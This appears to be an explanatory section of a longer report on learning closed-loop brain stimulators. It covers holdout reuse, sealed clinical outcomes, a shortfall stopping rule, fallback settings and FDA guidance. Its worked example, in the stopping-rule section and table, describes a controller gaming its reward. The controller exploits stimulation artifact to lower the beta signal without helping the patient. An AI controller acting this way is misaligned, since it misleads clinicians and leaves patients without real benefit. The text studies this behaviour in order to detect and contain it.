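The controller could benefit from learning from off periods, because they contain the cleanest recordings and without them it may never learn what the untreated signal looks like. Designers can keep much of this benefit by analysing the recordings themselves. They could measure the jump at each setting, estimate the artifact and exclude settings where it is large, without rewarding the controller for passing this check. They would still be selecting settings by their behaviour in short pauses, which could favour an artifact that fades slowly enough to look like a change in the brain. The longer assessment, which includes a clinical examination, should therefore play no part in choosing the settings.

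## Repeated use of the held-out outcome and rules for stopping

A clinical assessment is no longer fully held out once researchers use it to choose, retune or retrain a controller, even if the reward doesn't include it. Choosing the controller with the best score also makes that controller look better than it is, because part of its lead is usually luck.

### The best of twenty equal settings

Suppose a patient's true function score is 50 at each of 20 settings, and researchers measure each score with a standard error of 2 points. The largest of 20 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring setting will therefore score about 53.7 on average and look 3.7 points better than the average setting, although all 20 are equally good.

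Reassessing the winner on other days removes this bias. The new score will be 50 on average, with about a 3% chance of reaching 53.7 again. Researchers should report the new score alone, because averaging it with the old one would keep half of the bias.

Real settings usually differ a little. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-looking setting would seem 4.2 points better than average but would really be about 0.8 points better. It would still be a sensible choice, but reporting a gain of 4.2 points would overstate the true gain about fivefold.

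A new assessment corrects for scores that were high by chance, but not for bias in the measure itself. If a setting makes the patient answer more cheerfully, the ratings will be just as high the second time. To detect this bias, researchers need a different outcome that meets the conditions for independence set out earlier.

### How scores leak into the design

Machine-learning developers have a similar problem. They train a model on one set of data and estimate its accuracy on another, the holdout set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that the estimate is valid only if the model does not depend on the holdout set. In practice, developers often reuse the set to tune a model or decide when to stop training it. They can easily correct for the number of models they test if they chose them all in advance, but not if each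 new model depends on the last result.

The paper demonstrates the danger with simulated data. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, with 10,000 variables and a random label, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. The simulated analyst kept a variable if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was larger than one standard deviation of chance variation in each. About 500 variables would pass by luck, and a classifier built from 500 variables scored over 63% on both sets.

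The analyst had used the holdout set only to check single variables. Each selected variable correlated with the holdout labels at only about 0.015, but these small errors all raised the score on the holdout set, and together they produced the false 13 points. A team that retrains a controller after every clinic visit can accumulate small errors in the same way.

Some designs deliberately train the algorithm on clinicians' judgments. In *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues (2026) propose a dashboard that shows clinicians the brain signals, symptoms and stimulation settings behind an algorithm's recommendation. Clinicians could respond with structured feedback, which the algorithm would learn from as expert labels. This may well improve the algorithm, but the same clinicians' opinions could no longer serve as a held-out outcome.

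### Sealed outcomes and limited looks

One remedy is to tune the controller with one outcome and keep another sealed until the controller and the analysis are final. For example, a team might tune with a finger-tapping test while someone outside the team stores the patients' diaries. The diary entries should come from different days than the tapping tests, because a good day can raise both scores.

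While the diaries are sealed, nobody on the team can learn from them. If the controller harms patients in a way that only the diaries show, the team will discover it late. An independent monitor can read the diaries during the study and tell the team only whether to continue.

Dwork and colleagues show that each yes-or-no answer can at most double the risk that a later result is due to luck. Suppose a useless controller has a 0.1% chance of passing the sealed test. Three answers have eight possible sequences, and the team might choose a different next controller after each, so the risk for that controller is at most 0.8%. Ten answers have 1,024 possible sequences, which pushes the limit above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. If the monitor stops answering after a second failure, however, the team can test another controller after ten answers only if at most one was a failure. Only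 11 sequences meet that condition, so the limit is 1.1%.

Teams that need to see actual results can limit how many times they look. If they test five useless controllers on fresh data, each with a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is 23%. Testing each at 1% lowers that chance to about 5%, but each test then needs about 50% more patients to detect the same benefit. If each look depends on three months of treatment for depression, five looks take at least 15 months.

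### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a method, Thresholdout, that lets developers consult a holdout set many times. Applied to patients, it would work like this:

1. The team submits a controller together with its average clinical score, between 0 and 1, in a development group.
2. A program compares this average with the controller's average in a separate holdout group.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, the program returns the development average. The team learns only that the two roughly agree.
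4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise and the budget limit how much the team can learn about the particular people in the holdout group. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy of 63%. When 20 variables had a weak but real relation to the label, the analyst could still build a good classifier with Thresholdout.

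The method needs far more data than a trial of brain stimulators can supply. Suppose a team wants to test 20 controllers, with 95% confidence that every answer is within 0.1 of the truth, and allows for one controller whose development score is misleading. The theorem requires about 2.3 million people in the holdout group. If the team had fixed all 20 controllers in advance, a standard bound would require only about 330. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's values for direct use and used looser ones in their own experiment, which still had 10,000 holdout examples. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of failures the method can tolerate grows at most with the square of the size of the holdout set, so a small group reaches that limit quickly.

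Repeated measurements do not solve the problem, because the theorem assumes independent observations. A hundred diary days from each of 12 patients give 1,200 entries, but entries from the same patient are not independent. Controllers are also harder to test than classifiers. A developer can run a new classifier on old data, but those data don't show how patients would have fared under a new controller. The developer has to try the controller on patients or estimate its effect with a model, as Gao's team did. The reusable holdout is therefore better suited to testing how well a signal predicts symptoms in a large archive of recordings.

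### New patients and new weeks

The most convincing check is to freeze the controller and test it in patients who played no part in its development, but reserving patients for this test reduces statistical power. If a team has 24 patients and uses all of them in a within-patient comparison, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. If it reserves 12 for confirmation, the difference has to be about 0.9 standard deviations for the confirmatory test to have the same chance of detecting it.

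When a controller adapts to each person, testing it on new patients can confirm the tuning method, but confirming one patient's setting requires weeks of new data from that patient. Suppose a score from two weeks of diaries has a standard error of 2 points, and the new setting is truly 2 points better than the old one. The patient would need about 16 two-week periods on each setting, or 64 weeks in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Parkinson's disease can progress in that time, so small gains in a single patient may be impossible to confirm.

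A small trial can tune the AI system on an outcome that is quick to measure, withhold a slower one, and analyze the withheld outcome only once. A large harm is easier to detect than a small gain. Monitoring for harm has to continue after the trial.

### A rule for disagreement

A stopping rule can compare how much the patient has improved with how much the signal says they should have. Let *m*₀ and *y*₀ be the average signal and function score at a setting a clinician has examined, and *m* and *y* the averages over the latest four weeks. If earlier experiments have shown that each unit of the signal is worth *g* points of function, the shortfall is

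*D* = *g*(*m*₀ − *m*) − (*y* − *y*₀).

The gap is the gain predicted from the signal minus the patient's measured gain. It is near zero when the patient improves as much as predicted. It rises if the signal improves but the patient does not, or if the patient gets worse while the signal stays the same.

The threshold should depend on how much *D* varies by chance. The numbers here are invented because no trial has supplied the ones needed for such a rule. As in the earlier examples, *g* is 0.4. If the weekly signal has a standard deviation of 3 units, it contributes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points of noise. If the weekly function score has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the weekly standard deviation of *D* is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2 points. Averaging four independent weeks halves this to 1 point.

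With an alarm at 2.5 points, the chance of a false alarm is 0.6% in each four-week month and about 4% over six months. If a true shortfall of 3 points begins at the start of a month, the rule has a 69% chance of detecting it that month and takes about six weeks on average to detect it. Lowering the threshold to 2 points shortens the average delay to about five weeks but raises the six-month chance of a false alarm to 13%. A rule based on single weeks would need a threshold of 6 points to keep false alarms as rare as they are with the 2.5-point monthly rule, and would take 15 weeks on average to detect the same shortfall.

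Suppose a patient's beta reading starts at 20. For three months the controller makes modest, real improvements. At the start of the fourth month it finds a pulse frequency at which stimulation artifact lowers the reading by another 7.5 units without helping the patient. This creates a true shortfall of 3 points.

| Month | Beta reading | Expected gain | Measured gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
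| 1 | 19 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 17 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 14 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 3.6, alarm |
| 6, back at the starting setting | 21 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

By chance, the problem does not show up in the fourth month, so the alarm comes after eight weeks. The patient is still doing better than at the start, so a rule based on function alone would not have triggered an alarm. But the controller is now earning reward from an artifact, and its next change could harm the patient.

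An alarm does not identify the cause, since a chest infection or a change in medication could produce the same shortfall. A clinician has to examine the patient, and a short pause in stimulation can show whether the recording jumps. There must also be a second rule that triggers whenever function falls below a fixed limit, whatever the signal does.

The false-alarm rate depends on assumptions that may fail. Bad weeks often come together, and if neighbouring weeks had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a false alarm over six months would rise from about 4% to about 22%. A baseline that came from only eight weeks and was off by one standard error in the wrong direction would alone raise the chance to about 20%. An error in *g* matters most when the signal changes a lot. If the true value of *g* is 0.3, a 10-unit fall in the signal creates an apparent shortfall of 1 point by itself.

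The rule is much weaker for slow outcomes. Suppose a patient with depression has one interview a month, and the shortfall has a standard deviation of 4 points. Under the same standard of evidence, the threshold is 10 points. The rule would then have a 16% chance each month of detecting a true shortfall of 6 points, and would take about six months on average to detect it. This patient needs other protection, such as reports from relatives and tight limits on what the controller may try.

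### Returning to a safe setting

After this alarm, as after the earlier ones, learning should pause and the device should return to a setting that a clinician has checked. The last setting without an alarm is not safe enough, because detection lags. In the example, there was no alarm in the fourth month, although the artifact was already present. The device therefore returns to the starting setting and loses some real improvement. A clinic visit in the third month would have preserved most of that improvement.

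*Principles of Physiologic Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar response to faults. Academics developed the framework with staff of stimulator companies, including Medtronic and Saluda. A device should leave automatic control when it meets its exit criteria, meaning that it is unclear whether the patient is receiving appropriate adaptive stimulation. It then stays in a fallback mode, such as a fixed setting within the safe and effective range, until the fault is resolved and it meets the criteria for restarting.

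The right fallback depends on the disease. An adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease may return to continuous stimulation, while the NeuroPace epilepsy device suspends therapy after certain critical faults. Suspending stimulation could be dangerous for a patient whose Parkinson's symptoms return within minutes.

The device can make the switch automatically, since waiting for an appointment would prolong the problem. Resuming learning should require a clinician's approval, preferably from one who did not develop the controller and has no stake in its success. The patient should always be able to stop adaptive control, but should talk with a clinician before resuming it, because the setting that caused the alarm may also have felt good.

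Marks and colleagues also keep a clinician "on the loop" to set limits and check logs and alerts. They warn that clinicians remain just as responsible when automation lets them intervene less often. Their monitoring relies mainly on device data such as battery charge, electrode impedance and unexpected signal values. A smooth, low beta reading would not set off any of these checks, so designers would have to add a shortfall in the clinical outcome to the exit criteria.

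### What the framework and the FDA guidance ask for

Marks and colleagues call a measurement a biomarker only if the device uses it to adjust stimulation, so their definition excludes a trial's outcome measures. They list clinical examinations and patients' reports as the means of assessing each device. This describes good practice but doesn't require anyone to keep an outcome sealed.

The framework's example of spinal cord stimulation shows why the separation matters. Some stimulators for chronic pain keep the nerve fibres' electrical response to each pulse constant. According to the framework, this response is neither necessary nor sufficient for pain relief. A constant reading also does not guarantee constant nerve activation, because posture changes the distance between the electrode and the spinal cord. A controller could therefore keep its signal steady without relieving pain, and only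 the patient could report the failure.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers automatic control in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a final but nonbinding guidance document. It now carries a note about the revised quality regulation for device makers, which took effect on 2 February 2026 and which the FDA considers substantially similar to the old one. Parts of the guidance may apply to implanted neurostimulators, but the FDA warns that these devices can raise further issues, such as long-term use. The guidance's only specific recommendation for machine learning is that manufacturers describe the model, its training and how they divided the data.

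FDA's guidance recommends that manufacturers establish how well the measured signal reflects the variable they want to control. For EEG-guided anaesthesia, it mentions the effect of muscle relaxants. It also warns that a patient can deteriorate unnoticed while a device keeps a variable stable, because the usual alarm on that variable never sounds. FDA therefore recommends showing users how much treatment the device is delivering. A steadily rising current could then reveal worsening disease despite a normal reading. If an artifact made the reading falsely low, the current would not rise, so users would not get this warning.

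The guidance does not call for a clinical outcome separate from the control signal. It lets manufacturers choose whether to add sensors for redundancy or for more information about the patient. It makes no specific recommendations for clinical studies and refers manufacturers to general guidance on trials and to discussions with the agency. A trial may still use a separate outcome, as ADAPT-PD did with its diaries, but the trial tests the device before or at approval and does not test every change a learning controller makes later.

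FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers planned changes to learning software. The current version appears to be the final one from August 2025. A manufacturer can describe changes in advance, explain how it will develop and validate them, and assess their impact. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer does not need a new submission for each change the plan covers.

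This guidance comes closer to the remedies for leakage. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the agency distinguishes training, tuning and test data. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), lists sequestered test sets, controls on overfitting, and criteria for accepting or rolling back an update.

A held-out test needs a separate outcome as well as separate data. Suppose a manufacturer tests an updated controller on sealed beta recordings from 1,000 new patients. The test could show that the controller lowers beta readings in people it was not trained on, yet fail to detect an artifact that affects all of their recordings. The manufacturer would also need to seal a clinical measure.

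A manufacturer could do this within the existing documents. The plan for software changes could make a clinical score a condition for accepting each update and limit how often developers may see that score. The device's exit criteria could include the shortfall rule, and its fallback could be the last setting a clinician examined. This arrangement would work less well for a controller that changes its own rule every few minutes, because no clinical outcome can be assessed that quickly. The plan would therefore have to restrict such a controller to clinically tested settings, as discussed earlier.
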